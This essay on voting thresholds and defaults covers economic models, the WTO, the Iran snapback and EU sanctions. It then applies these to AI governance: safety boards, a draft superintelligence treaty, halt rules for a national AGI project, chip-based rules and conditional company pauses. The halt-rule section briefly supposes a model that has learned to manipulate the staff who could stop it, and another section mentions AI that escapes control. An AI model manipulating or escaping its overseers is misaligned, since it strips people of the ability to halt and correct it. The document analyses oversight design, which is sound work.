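A group can also learn about a project by delaying it. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg 2024) describes two regions that must both agree to build a railway. Each would pay part of the cost, and a firm would then open a factory in one of them. The firm will announce the location at some unknown time. After that, the region without the factory will always veto the railway, so the two can agree only while neither knows which of them will benefit.

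Suppose the factory is worth 1 to the region that gets it, and the railway costs each region 0.2. Region A initially has a 60% chance of getting the factory. If the firm chooses A, it could announce this at any time, but if it chooses B, it will say nothing until the railway is built. Each month of silence therefore makes B more likely to get the factory. Both regions are patient, so delay itself does not make them worse off.

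Region A supports the railway until its chance of getting the factory falls to 20%, when its expected gain reaches zero. Region B becomes more hopeful as time passes, so it waits. But it agrees at the last moment because it knows that A is about to withdraw its support. There is a 50% chance that the firm has made no announcement by then, in which case the railway passes.

If each region pays c, the railway in this example passes with probability 0.4/(1 − c). Raising c from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore raises the probability from 50% to 67%. The higher cost makes the project worse but more likely to pass, because region A stops supporting the railway sooner. This forces B to agree sooner and leaves less time for an announcement.

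If both regions approved the cheaper railway immediately, A would expect to gain 0.4 and B 0.2. Because B waits, A expects to gain nothing and B 0.3, so the total falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A deadline that forced a vote at the start would double the total gain, although B would be worse off. Ginzburg finds that a deadline is often best in his model because the group learns too much, which is the opposite of Strulovici's main result. Strulovici's group has to adopt the risky option to learn about it, whereas Ginzburg's learns while keeping the default, and what it learns makes agreement impossible.

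### Blocking a change to protect a later vote

Members may also block a change because of its effect on later votes, even if they all want it now. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study negotiations in which each agreement remains the default until the parties reach another. Because each decision affects their later bargaining positions, members disagree more often than they would if the default were fixed.

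Suppose two parties must agree on any change to a budget, and a recession makes both want higher spending this year. The more frugal party would gain 1 from the increase. But next year it may want to cut spending again while the other party refuses, which would lose it 3. If it thinks the chance of this is above one in three, it will block the increase now, even though both parties want it. A clause ending the increase after a year would remove this reason to block it. Dziuda and Loeper show that, under certain conditions, parties that are patient enough may never agree on anything, even if their preferences are almost the same.

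In *Deadlock on the Board*, Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2019) describe a related problem on company boards. Directors in their model may prefer a bad default because it will be easy to replace.

In a simplified case that lasts two years, two directors must both agree to replace the chief executive. The current one is worth 0 a year to the company. A candidate worth 2 a year is available now but won't be next year. Next year a different candidate will appear, worth 1 to the company and equally likely to be an outsider or an insider. One director favours outsiders and the other insiders, and each adds 9 to the value of a candidate of the kind they favour.

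Suppose two directors must both agree to replace a weak executive, whom they value at 0. They can hire a better candidate now, worth 2 to each of them, or wait for next year's candidate, whom one director will value at 10 and the other at 1. If they wait, both will accept next year's candidate, because even the second director prefers 1 to 0, and the average value will be 5.5. If they hire the better candidate now, the second director will veto next year's candidate to keep an executive worth 2.

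| Decision this year | Value to each director this year | Expected value to each director next year | Total for each director | Total for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weak executive | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Hire the better candidate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Hire the better candidate, with a binding promise to accept next year's | 2 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 3 |

Without a binding promise, both directors vote to keep an executive they consider worse than the available candidate. Both would prefer the outcome in the last row, but next year one of them will have a reason to break the promise.

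Donaldson and colleagues point out that directors may prefer certain policies because of private interests, mistaken beliefs or reasonable differences of opinion. The last column counts the extra 9 as a bias. If a director were right about the value of outsiders, the company would also gain from hiring one, but the two directors would still block the better candidate this year.

Long tenure can make deadlock worse because directors who expect to stay care more about future votes. In the example, suppose each director counts next year's value only if they are still on the board. Both directors then do better by hiring the better candidate if their chance of staying is below about 57%.

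Diversity of opinion can also make deadlock worse. If both directors favoured outsiders, they would hire the better candidate now, because they could agree to replace him if an outsider appeared. The company would get 3.5 on average instead of 1. It would still lose some value, because half the time they would replace an executive worth 2 with one worth 1. If each director added only 4 for a favoured candidate, directors with opposite preferences would also hire the better candidate now, and would then keep him for a total of 4. This matches the paper's general result that a diverse board serves shareholders better than a like-minded one when biases are small, but worse when they are large.

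Giving current directors some influence over new appointments can also reduce deadlock, because directors who expect allies later have less reason to block good candidates now. Too much influence would let them fill the board with people who share their biases.

These results are theoretical, and evidence that boards get stuck does not show why they do. Donaldson and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of directors reported being unable to decide some issues, and 30% had encountered a dispute that threatened the company's survival. They also describe Uber's 2017 search for a chief executive, a post that stayed empty for several months. Bloomberg reported that some people thought Travis Kalanick, a director and former chief executive, would prefer a weak successor because that would improve his chance of returning. The story resembles the model, but it rests on other people's views of one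 director's motives. Personal conflict or ordinary disagreement about the candidates could also have caused the delay.

### Why committees seek consensus

The prospect of later votes can also make members more willing to compromise. In *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions*, Macé and Treibich (2023) consider committees that face a long series of separate proposals. Members sometimes accept a proposal that hurts them because they expect their colleagues to do the same for them later.

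In one example, three members vote on two types of proposal. The first type gives one member a payoff of 5, another 1 and the last −3. The second gives one member 5 and each of the others −1. Both types are worth an average of 1 per member, and each member is equally likely to be in any position. If members vote only once and follow their own interests, neither type passes under unanimity and only the first passes under simple majority.

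If the votes continue indefinitely, the members can agree to pass everything and return to voting selfishly if anyone breaks the agreement. Suppose they give all future decisions together four times the weight of the current one. Under unanimity, a member who would lose 3 from a proposal still votes for it, because she expects future gains worth 4 and a veto would leave her with nothing now or later.

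Under simple majority, the agreement requires a smaller sacrifice, because only the second type of proposal needs a vote from someone it hurts, and that member loses only 1. But members also lose less by breaking the agreement. If nine proposals in ten are of the first type, selfish voting would still bring a member future gains worth 3.6, while accepting the loss of 1 would leave her with 3, so she refuses. The agreement would hold under simple majority only if members gave the future ten times the weight of the present decision, compared with three times under unanimity. If only half the proposals were of the first type, twice the weight would be enough under simple majority, so unanimity does not always make cooperation easier.

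Macé and Treibich show that when members care enough about the future, every proposal they accept can pass unanimously, even if the rule requires fewer votes and some members dislike each proposal. This could explain why many committees decide by consensus when their rules don't require it. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli made a similar argument about international organisations in 2006. In their model, an action works only if every country takes part, and they all take part when enough of them favour it.

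Some laboratory evidence supports this account. Macé and Treibich cite experiments in which people voted against their own interests to repay others who had done the same for them. They also cite simulations and experiments by Charroin and Vanberg, in which trading votes made groups better off under unanimity but not always under simple majority.

The model fits a body such as the Council of the European Union, which passes more than 300 acts a year on many subjects, better than it fits a central bank, where each decision sets the default for the next meeting. The model also allows less cooperative outcomes, including one in which everyone always votes selfishly. Members have little reason to accept a loss now in return for support later if their committee rarely meets or they will soon leave it.

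## What takes effect when the members do not agree

The models so far concern how many votes should be needed to override a given default. A body also has to choose the default, and under a unanimity rule that choice can matter more than how the members vote.

Suppose five members each vote for or against a measure, which gives 32 possible voting patterns. The measure could require a set number of votes to take effect, or it could take effect by default unless that same number vote against it.

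| Votes needed to override the default | Patterns in which reversing the default changes the result |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 of 32 |
| 4 of 5 | 20 of 32 |
| 5 of 5 | 30 of 32 |

Under simple majority, the five members' votes produce the same result whichever option is the default. Under unanimity, this is true only when all five vote the same way, because the default takes effect if even one member dissents. Changing the default from rejection to adoption therefore moves the veto from the measure's opponents to its supporters.

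### Four kinds of default

Suppose two countries share a fishery and must agree on any change to the yearly catch. The more cautious country wants a catch of 20,000 tonnes and the other wants 80,000. Each loses one unit for every thousand tonnes between the actual catch and the one it wants. With no limit, the catch would be 100,000 tonnes. Each country accepts only a deal that leaves it at least as well off as no deal, and they never settle on one catch when another would be better for both.

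| Default | Catch without a deal (thousand tonnes) | Catch they could settle on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: fishing stays unlimited | 100 | 60 to 80 |
| Reversed: the fishery closes unless both agree to open it | 0 | 20 to 40 |
| Expiring: a limit of 50 lapses at the end of the year | 50, then 100 | 50, then 60 to 80 |
| Intermediate fallback: a permanent limit of 50 | 50 | 50 |

The cautious country much prefers the worst deal it can get when the fishery closes by default (40) to the best deal it can get when fishing is unlimited by default (60). Skilled negotiation therefore cannot make up for a default of unlimited fishing.

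A *fixed default* continues the status quo, which gives power to those who are content with it. In the example, the keener country can demand favours on other subjects in return for accepting any limit. A *reversed default* gives the same power to the supporters of a measure, who can keep it in force after the reason for it has gone. If someone has to trigger the measure first, they may do so on a pretext.

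Under an *expiring default*, a measure stays in force until a set date unless the members agree to end it, and lapses on that date unless they agree to renew it. Bargaining power shifts to the measure's opponents as the date approaches, and they can ask for concessions at every renewal. The threat to block renewal is most useful to members who would lose least if the measure lapsed.

An *intermediate fallback* is a compromise that takes effect when the members can't agree. For example, if the EU starts a year without a budget, it can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. Members have less to gain from holding out under such a fallback, but they also have less reason to negotiate. In the fishery, any fallback between 20 and 80 would last because one country or the other would veto every change, so whoever writes the fallback may be making the final decision.

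### Reports and judges at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses both a fixed default and a reversed one in the same disputes. When one member complains about another's trade measures, a panel hears the case and writes a report. The report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, made up of all WTO members, adopts it. WTO rules require this body to decide by consensus, which means that no member present objects.

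Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists three exceptions: setting up a panel, adopting a report and authorising retaliation. In these cases a request succeeds unless every member present opposes it, which trade lawyers call *negative consensus*. Blocking a report would require even the country that won the case to object, so adoption is practically automatic. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, adoption needed a consensus in favour, so the losing country could block it. *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* gives the current time limit for adoption as 60 days after a report's circulation, unless a party appeals or the members reject the report by consensus.

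A single country can still delay a panel slightly. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American import duties. If Brazil repeats the request at a later meeting, an American objection alone will not stop it.

Appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel reports, need an ordinary consensus. Its judges serve fixed terms, so if members can't agree on replacements, the seats become empty. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear an appeal. At the November 2026 meeting, a group of 132 members, represented by Colombia, proposed for the 102nd time to begin filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. The United States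 complains that the judges created rights and obligations that are not in the WTO agreements, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

The empty seats have weakened negative consensus as well. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal. The panel's report cannot be adopted until the appeal is over, and nobody can hear the appeal, so the loser has in effect regained the veto it had under the GATT. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counts 25 of these "appeals into the void", including four in the past year. Many losing countries have chosen not to appeal, so the panel system still works when they are willing to accept a ruling. The WTO's director general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, defends the panel system on similar grounds in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists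 priority reform* (2026).

In 2020, some members set up their own fallback, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear appeals between participating members. According to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, the arrangement has 62 members, which account for 60.4% of world trade. But it binds only those who join, and a country that wants to keep the option of appealing into the void has no reason to join.

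The consensus rule explains why the seats are empty. The 132 sponsors are about 80% of the WTO's 166 members, so a three-quarters rule would have let them start the selection. But the consensus rule did not cause the American complaint. If the other members had outvoted the United States, it might have refused to comply with the new judges' rulings, which would also have left the court weak because the United States is the largest importer.

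The WTO also recently let an expiring default lapse. In 1998 its members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streaming, and they renewed the agreement several times. It ended on 30 March 2026, after a ministerial conference in Cameroon failed to reach consensus. The United States and the EU wanted to make it permanent, while some developing countries worried about lost revenue and only had to withhold their agreement for it to lapse. Members may now charge these duties but do not have to. By May, 60 members had agreed to a permanent ban among themselves, which they could do without a consensus of the full membership.

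### The return of sanctions on Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Some governments worried that Iran might break its promises after the sanctions ended. New sanctions would then need a new resolution, which Russia or China might veto.

The resolution therefore reversed the default. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reprints the text, which sets out the following steps:

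1. Any state taking part in the deal can notify the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
2. The Council must then vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution, the old sanctions return 30 days after the notification, unless the complaining state reports that the problem has been resolved.

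Continued sanctions relief therefore needed the usual nine votes and no veto, so once a participant had complained, any permanent member could bring the sanctions back with a veto. A permanent member that was also a participant could both complain and veto. Germany, a participant without a permanent seat, could complain but needed others to vote against continued relief. Diplomats call this mechanism *snapback*.

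The resolution, and with it the power to bring back the sanctions, was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before that date. The British representative said her country had offered to support an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. When a power like this is about to expire, its holders have a reason to use it or trade it for concessions first.

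On 19 September, four Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, the Council rejected a six-month extension of the relief by the same vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

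No veto was needed to bring back the sanctions on Iran, because continued relief fell five votes short in the Security Council. The result still depended on the reversed default, under which the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. If the same nine members had proposed new sanctions in the ordinary way, they would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal and kept the sanctions lifted. The European governments' complaint arose from a political dispute. They said Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal, while Russia and China placed much of the blame on the United States, which left the deal in 2018.

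A default also loses force when members dispute that it applies. Russia and China maintain that the complaint was invalid and that all the sanctions ended with the resolution on 18 October 2025. They could not stop the sanctions from returning, but enforcing them takes further decisions, for which the usual default still holds. A panel of experts was supposed to report on violations, but Russia and China rejected the eight candidates that UN officials proposed for it. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate, with 11 members voting in favour and two abstaining. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the Council's sanctions committee for Iran has no chair and cannot work.

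Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. France may help set up a monitoring group outside the Council, as happened after Russia ended the monitoring of North Korea in 2024, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). The reversed default restored the legal ban but did not protect the means of enforcing it, which would have required Resolution 2231 to make the panel and its appointments automatic as well.

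### European sanctions on Russia

The EU's sanctions on Russia are the reverse of the Iranian case, because they end unless all 27 member states renew them. Until 2026, they usually ran for six months at a time. The EU has never let them lapse entirely, so the rule's effects appear in the concessions members obtained at each renewal.

This bargaining was unusually visible in the renewal of September 2026, when travel bans and asset freezes on about 3,000 people and organisations were due to end on the 15th. Most governments wanted to extend them for a year. Slovakia wanted six months and the removal of several names, and blocked agreement on 2 and 9 September, according to *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026). A day before the deadline, the governments extended the measures by a week, as HNonline's *EÚ predĺžila sankcie proti ruským občanom o sedem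 dní* (2026) reported.

Deutschlandfunk's *Ukraine-Krieg* reports that France then joined Slovakia in asking the EU to remove the billionaire Alisher Usmanov from the sanctions list, citing national security. Luxembourg, which faces a large damages claim from the banker Mikhail Fridman, reportedly would consent only if he was removed too. Poland and the Baltic states objected. Ireland, chairing the talks, proposed removing both men in return for extending the other sanctions for three years, and the governments agreed just before the second deadline.

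Latvia at first blocked the deal because it wanted tougher sanctions. But its veto would have ended the sanctions on all 3,000 names, including the two it wanted to keep. In the end it abstained, which does not prevent unanimity under EU rules. Every member had the same formal veto, but the veto was much more useful to a government that could accept the sanctions lapsing.

The members also bargained over the length of the extension. A member that insists on six months can make demands again six months later. Similarly, in Dziuda and Loeper's budget example, a party blocks a change to protect its later position. Supporters of the sanctions gave up two prominent names and avoided five further renewal votes before September 2029.

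Three months earlier, the EU had extended its separate economic sanctions, which cover trade, finance and energy, for twelve months instead of six. European Pravda's *Офіційно* (2026) attributes the longer term to Viktor Orbán's defeat in Hungary's parliamentary election, since his government had regularly blocked EU decisions to win concessions. The voting rule and the default had not changed, so the change came from politics. However, the September talks show that replacing one such government still leaves others able to block decisions to win concessions.

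### Moving the Russian assets to another rule

The EU also froze the reserves that Russia's central bank held in Europe, most of them at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. This freeze, too, depended on unanimous renewal every six months. The EU was considering a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen assets, and Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that a single vote against renewal, such as Hungary's, would have put the plan at risk.

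On 12 December 2025, the member states banned any transfer of the assets under Article 122 of an EU treaty, which allows emergency economic measures by *qualified majority*. That normally means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) has no expiry date. The ban is to end when Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The European Commission must propose winding it down, and the member states must adopt the proposal.

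The regulation therefore changed both the threshold and the default. Before, one government could release the assets by refusing to renew the freeze. Now no single government can release them or keep them frozen, and those who want to release them have to find a majority. The EU's measures stand as follows:

| Measure | Latest decision | If the members do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | 25 June 2026 | They lapse after 31 July 2027 |
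| Sanctions on people and organisations | 22 September 2026 | They lapse after 22 September 2029 |
| Ban on transferring central-bank assets | 12 December 2025 | It continues, with a first review due by 31 December 2026 |

The assets might have stayed frozen anyway, since every earlier renewal had succeeded and the Hungarian government that worried the other members lost power a few months later. But a lender needs to know in advance that the assets will stay frozen, and a unanimous vote every six months could not guarantee that.

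SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute for European policy studies, also warns that states which strongly opposed the change could retaliate by blocking other decisions that still need unanimity, and that Article 122 allows little democratic control. Russia's central bank has challenged the regulation in the EU's courts. According to Interfax (2026), the bank argues that the EU used a majority vote to get around a requirement for unanimity. If the court agreed, decisions about the assets would again need the unanimity that the regulation was meant to avoid.

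### Who chooses the default

A group that votes on its own rules needs a rule for that vote, with its own threshold and default. In their 2004 paper *Choosing How to Choose*, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a threshold *self-stable* if a group voting under it would not replace it with any other threshold.

In the model, members differ in how likely they are to favour future changes, and each wants the group's decisions to go their way as often as possible. Suppose a group has three cautious members, who will each favour 30% of future proposals, and two eager members, who will each favour 90%. All five decide independently.

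| Votes needed for a change | A cautious member gets their way | An eager member gets their way | Self-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 30% | 90% | No |
| 2 of 5 | 37% | 91% | No |
| 3 of 5 | 67% | 63% | No |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 27% | Yes |
| 5 of 5 | 72% | 12% | No |

If the group starts with simple majority, the three cautious members can vote to require four votes. Returning to simple majority would then also take four votes, which the two eager members cannot get. If the group starts with unanimity, all five will agree to lower the threshold to four, because even the cautious members sometimes want a change that one colleague would block.

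Self-stable rules are not always good ones. The five members of this group get their way, on average, 65% of the time under simple majority but only 58% under the four-vote rule. Barberà and Jackson also showed that some groups have no self-stable threshold at all. A group can deal with both problems by setting a separate, higher threshold for changing its rules. If this group used simple majority for ordinary decisions but required four votes to change that rule, simple majority would last, because only three members would want to replace it.

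The table also shows the effect of reversing the default. If the group keeps its four-vote threshold, a proposal then passes unless four members reject it. Two supporters are enough to pass it, so the two-vote row applies. The eager members would get their way 91% of the time instead of 27%, and the cautious members 37% instead of 78%, so the cautious members would not agree to the reversal.

Under unanimity, anyone who gains from the present default can protect it by vetoing changes to it. WTO members could fill the empty seats by extending negative consensus to appointments, but amending the dispute rules itself requires consensus, so the United States could block that too. In the EU, supporters of the sanctions got a longer term by agreeing to drop two names from the list, and they kept the central-bank assets frozen by using a legal basis that required fewer votes.

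All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 2231, which changed the Council's default. They included Russia and China, which gave up in advance their power to stop the old sanctions on Iran from returning. The resolution also gave Iran the relief that both countries wanted, and nobody yet knew whether the snapback would ever be needed. By September 2025 the members knew the answer, and a proposal to create the snapback then would almost certainly have been vetoed.

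## Boards that pause, restrict or release AI systems

The Security Council, the WTO and the EU publish their voting rules, but AI companies have published much less about how their safety bodies decide. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the company's board, can delay a model's release over safety concerns, but OpenAI didn't say how many votes a delay takes when it announced this power in 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint board to review powerful models before release, and their 2023 descriptions of it give no voting threshold. At Anthropic, an independent trust chooses some of the company's directors. A supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without its trustees' consent, but Anthropic's 2023 description doesn't specify the size of that supermajority. An outsider can't tell from documents like these whether one worried member could stop a release.

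Researchers have written more detailed rules for bodies that don't exist yet. Nobody has voted under those rules, so we can only infer their effects from their wording and from models and records of other institutions.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people at every mental task until they can do so safely. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, and a technical body would run the treaty from day to day. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, with some exceptions, and does not restrict runs below 10²².

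| Decision | Who must agree | If they do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| New council policy or a treaty amendment | Every council member | The old rules stay |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Every council member | No inspection takes place |
| Starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | US and Chinese inspectors, in writing | The run does not start |
| Pausing a run that shows worrying behaviour | The technical body, with no council member's veto | The run continues |
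| Changing the limits in an emergency | The technical body's head for 30 days, then every council member | The change lapses |

A medium-sized training run therefore needs both countries' approval to start. If it later looks dangerous, the technical body can order a pause, but each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including pause orders. So the more worried country can stop a run from starting, but if it approves the run, the more confident country can block a later pause. In the investment model of Garlappi and colleagues, this combination led a pessimist to reject projects he would have accepted if exit were easier. If governments reasoned the same way, exempting pause orders from the veto could make both countries more willing to approve runs.

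Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It protects equally against pressure to tighten them. That may matter more, because the limits can become looser without a vote as training methods improve and the same number of operations produces a more capable model. The draft restricts research into such improvements, but Scher and colleagues accept that some may happen anyway. If the technical body's head then lowers a limit in an emergency, either country can let the old limit return after 30 days.

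The consensus rule also lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues took the idea of these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The draft partly makes up for the weaker rule by letting both countries gather their own intelligence, including by satellite, and by protecting whistleblowers.

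The most drastic measures have the lowest threshold. Any member country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act alone, using military force as a last resort, and the council reviews the action afterwards. If ten governments each had an independent 2% chance of mistaking harmless work for such a project, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one did. This figure illustrates the unilateralist's curse but is not an estimate of the real risk, because governments share intelligence and have strong reasons to avoid a war. Scher and colleagues reply that states already act alone when they feel threatened, and that an explicit threat is a better deterrent.

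### Halting and resuming a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government could safely run a single national project to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks. She proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately by telling a designated colleague to stop it. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

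The staff member might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior official within a few more hours. A longer halt would need more senior approval. The US president could also order a halt.

The project could move forward only if its technical staff presented a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board accepted it. The board would vote before and after the main stage of training, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions, such as a change to reporting requirements, and supermajorities for decisions that may be irreversible. She doesn't say how large the supermajority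 should be.

Her rules don't make clear whether training resumes or stays halted when the board approves neither. If extending a halt needs approval, training should resume when the board doesn't give it. But she also lists resuming training among the decisions that might need a supermajority, which implies that training should stay halted without one. Suppose that resuming takes four of five votes and extending the halt takes three. If three members want to resume and two want to extend, neither side has enough votes, and the outcome depends on a default that the board would have to specify in advance. Her demand for a safety case before training resumes suggests that she would keep it halted.

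The proposal makes stopping easier than continuing because a mistaken halt causes a short delay, while she thinks a loss of control could be permanent. Another reason is that technical staff may see a danger before anyone else. Toyota uses the same principle in its factories, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop it.

### Rules built into AI chips

Both proposals rely on people to obey the rules after a vote. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to build the rules into AI chips. Each chip would have a second, protected processor that blocks forbidden uses. A group of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, would change the rules by signing a software update.

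In their basic version, every approver must sign an update. Aarne and Petrie point out that the most risk-tolerant approver then largely determines how strict the rules are, as the 2% member does when the board of five votes on a pause.

Each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a current update would lock. One approver could then shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the old rules. On the board of five, only the members who estimate 2% and 5% would rather keep the system running unchanged than let it lock, so an extension would pass only if it required no more than two signatures.

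If an extension takes only one signature, an approver could also publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but again lets approvers threaten to shut everything down. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can make demands of the third.

States could instead change the rules with k of n votes. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on having enough votes to block a change alone. They put that at n − k votes, but blocking takes n − k + 1.

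A fallback could make such a vote easier to accept. A chip whose update expired would return to a basic set of rules that allowed small computations and perhaps most uses other than research on new AI. A state that disliked an update could refuse to install it and still use its chips for those purposes. The fallback has the same advantage as the partial EU budget in the last section. But Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology, and major states would probably not accept being indefinitely unable to develop advanced AI.

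### When a limit on AI should end

A body that restricts AI also has to decide when to lift the restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none defines a success condition that would end the treaty. They mostly set out how a country can leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement. During that term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The conditions would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories couldn't agree on them, they could agree to a two-year extension or end the agreement.

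This appears to make the limit an expiring default, because the five-year term ends unless the signatories agree to extend it. The least worried signatory would then gain bargaining power near the end of the term, as Slovakia did when the EU's sanctions on Russia came up for renewal. Scher and colleagues would give their treaty no end date, which favours the most cautious council member instead. Finke requires the signatories' consent because they will disagree about how dangerous AI is, and an organisation deciding alone might set conditions that are too lax or too strict for them. If full agreement seems unlikely, Finke suggests naming a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

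A country's right to withdraw can matter as much as its vote. Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a major AI data centre. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make a departing country give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. If the other countries would return to unrestricted development as soon as one left, any country could end the limit for everyone by withdrawing. The others would have until the end of the notice period to persuade it to stay.

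### Pausing only if rivals pause

Companies can limit themselves without a treaty, but each may fear that its rivals will continue. This fear can change a commitment, as it did in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, an early version implied that the company would pause if its models became too capable for it to show that they were safe. By 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less cautious company was overtaking it. The February 2026 version dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

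A company might attach such a condition because pausing alone removes only its own share of the risk. Suppose three companies contribute equally to the risk of a harm in which each would lose 100 units, and each company that pauses loses 8. A company that estimates the total risk at 20% expects to lose 20 units if nobody pauses and 8 if all three do. If it pauses alone, it loses 8 and still faces two-thirds of the risk, for an expected loss of 21.3. It would therefore join a general pause but not pause alone. Joining a general pause is worthwhile if the company estimates the total risk at more than 8%, but pausing alone requires an estimate above 24%, or above 40% if there are five companies.

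If every company will pause only when all the others do, the result resembles a unanimity rule in which the default is to continue. The company least worried about the risk then decides whether they pause. For example, if three companies estimated the risk at 5%, 15% and 20%, and only the last two thought their estimates justified a pause, the first would prevent it.

The condition can work even less well than a unanimity rule. If the estimates were 10%, 15% and 20%, all three companies would prefer a general pause and would vote for it. Without a vote, each might wait for the others to stop first, so none would stop. One remedy is a contract that takes effect only when all three have signed it, provided each can check that the others comply.

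A weaker condition could allow a partial pause. Suppose the companies with estimates of 15% and 20% agreed to pause together even if the company with the 5% estimate continued. They would remove two-thirds of the risk, so the break-even estimate for each would be 12%, and both would gain by their own estimates. The agreement would have to be binding, because each would do better by continuing while the other paused.

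A company with a lead can also pause without falling behind. But this makes its closest rival pivotal and limits the pause to the length of the lead. Between countries, the lead may be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

The companies may want a joint pause more than their separate policies suggest. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. This is consistent with a deadlock, though it could also reflect different views about what a slowdown should involve.

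### How far experts' estimates differ

The members of a real AI board would probably disagree as much as the board of five. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences said that AI able to outperform people at every task would have at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That year, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put it at 10% to 25%. These figures predate much of AI's recent progress and are opinions that nobody can yet check.

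Suppose a board is deciding whether to pause an AI system, and the break-even probability of harm is 10%. The board draws its five members at random from a large group in which 38% put the probability of harm at 10% or more, and each member votes on their own estimate.

| Votes needed to pause | Chance that the board pauses the system |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 91% |
| 2 of 5 | 63% |
| 3 of 5 | 28% |
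| 4 of 5 | 7% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.8% |

With the same people and evidence, changing the threshold takes a pause from nearly certain to nearly impossible. The survey asked about AI's long-term effects, but estimates for a particular system could be closer together, especially after a board discusses it.

The choice of members matters too. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that researchers who work directly on AI safety tend to give higher risk estimates than machine-learning researchers in general. She also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew more about them tended to be more worried. Learning about the subject may lead people to see a real danger, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it.

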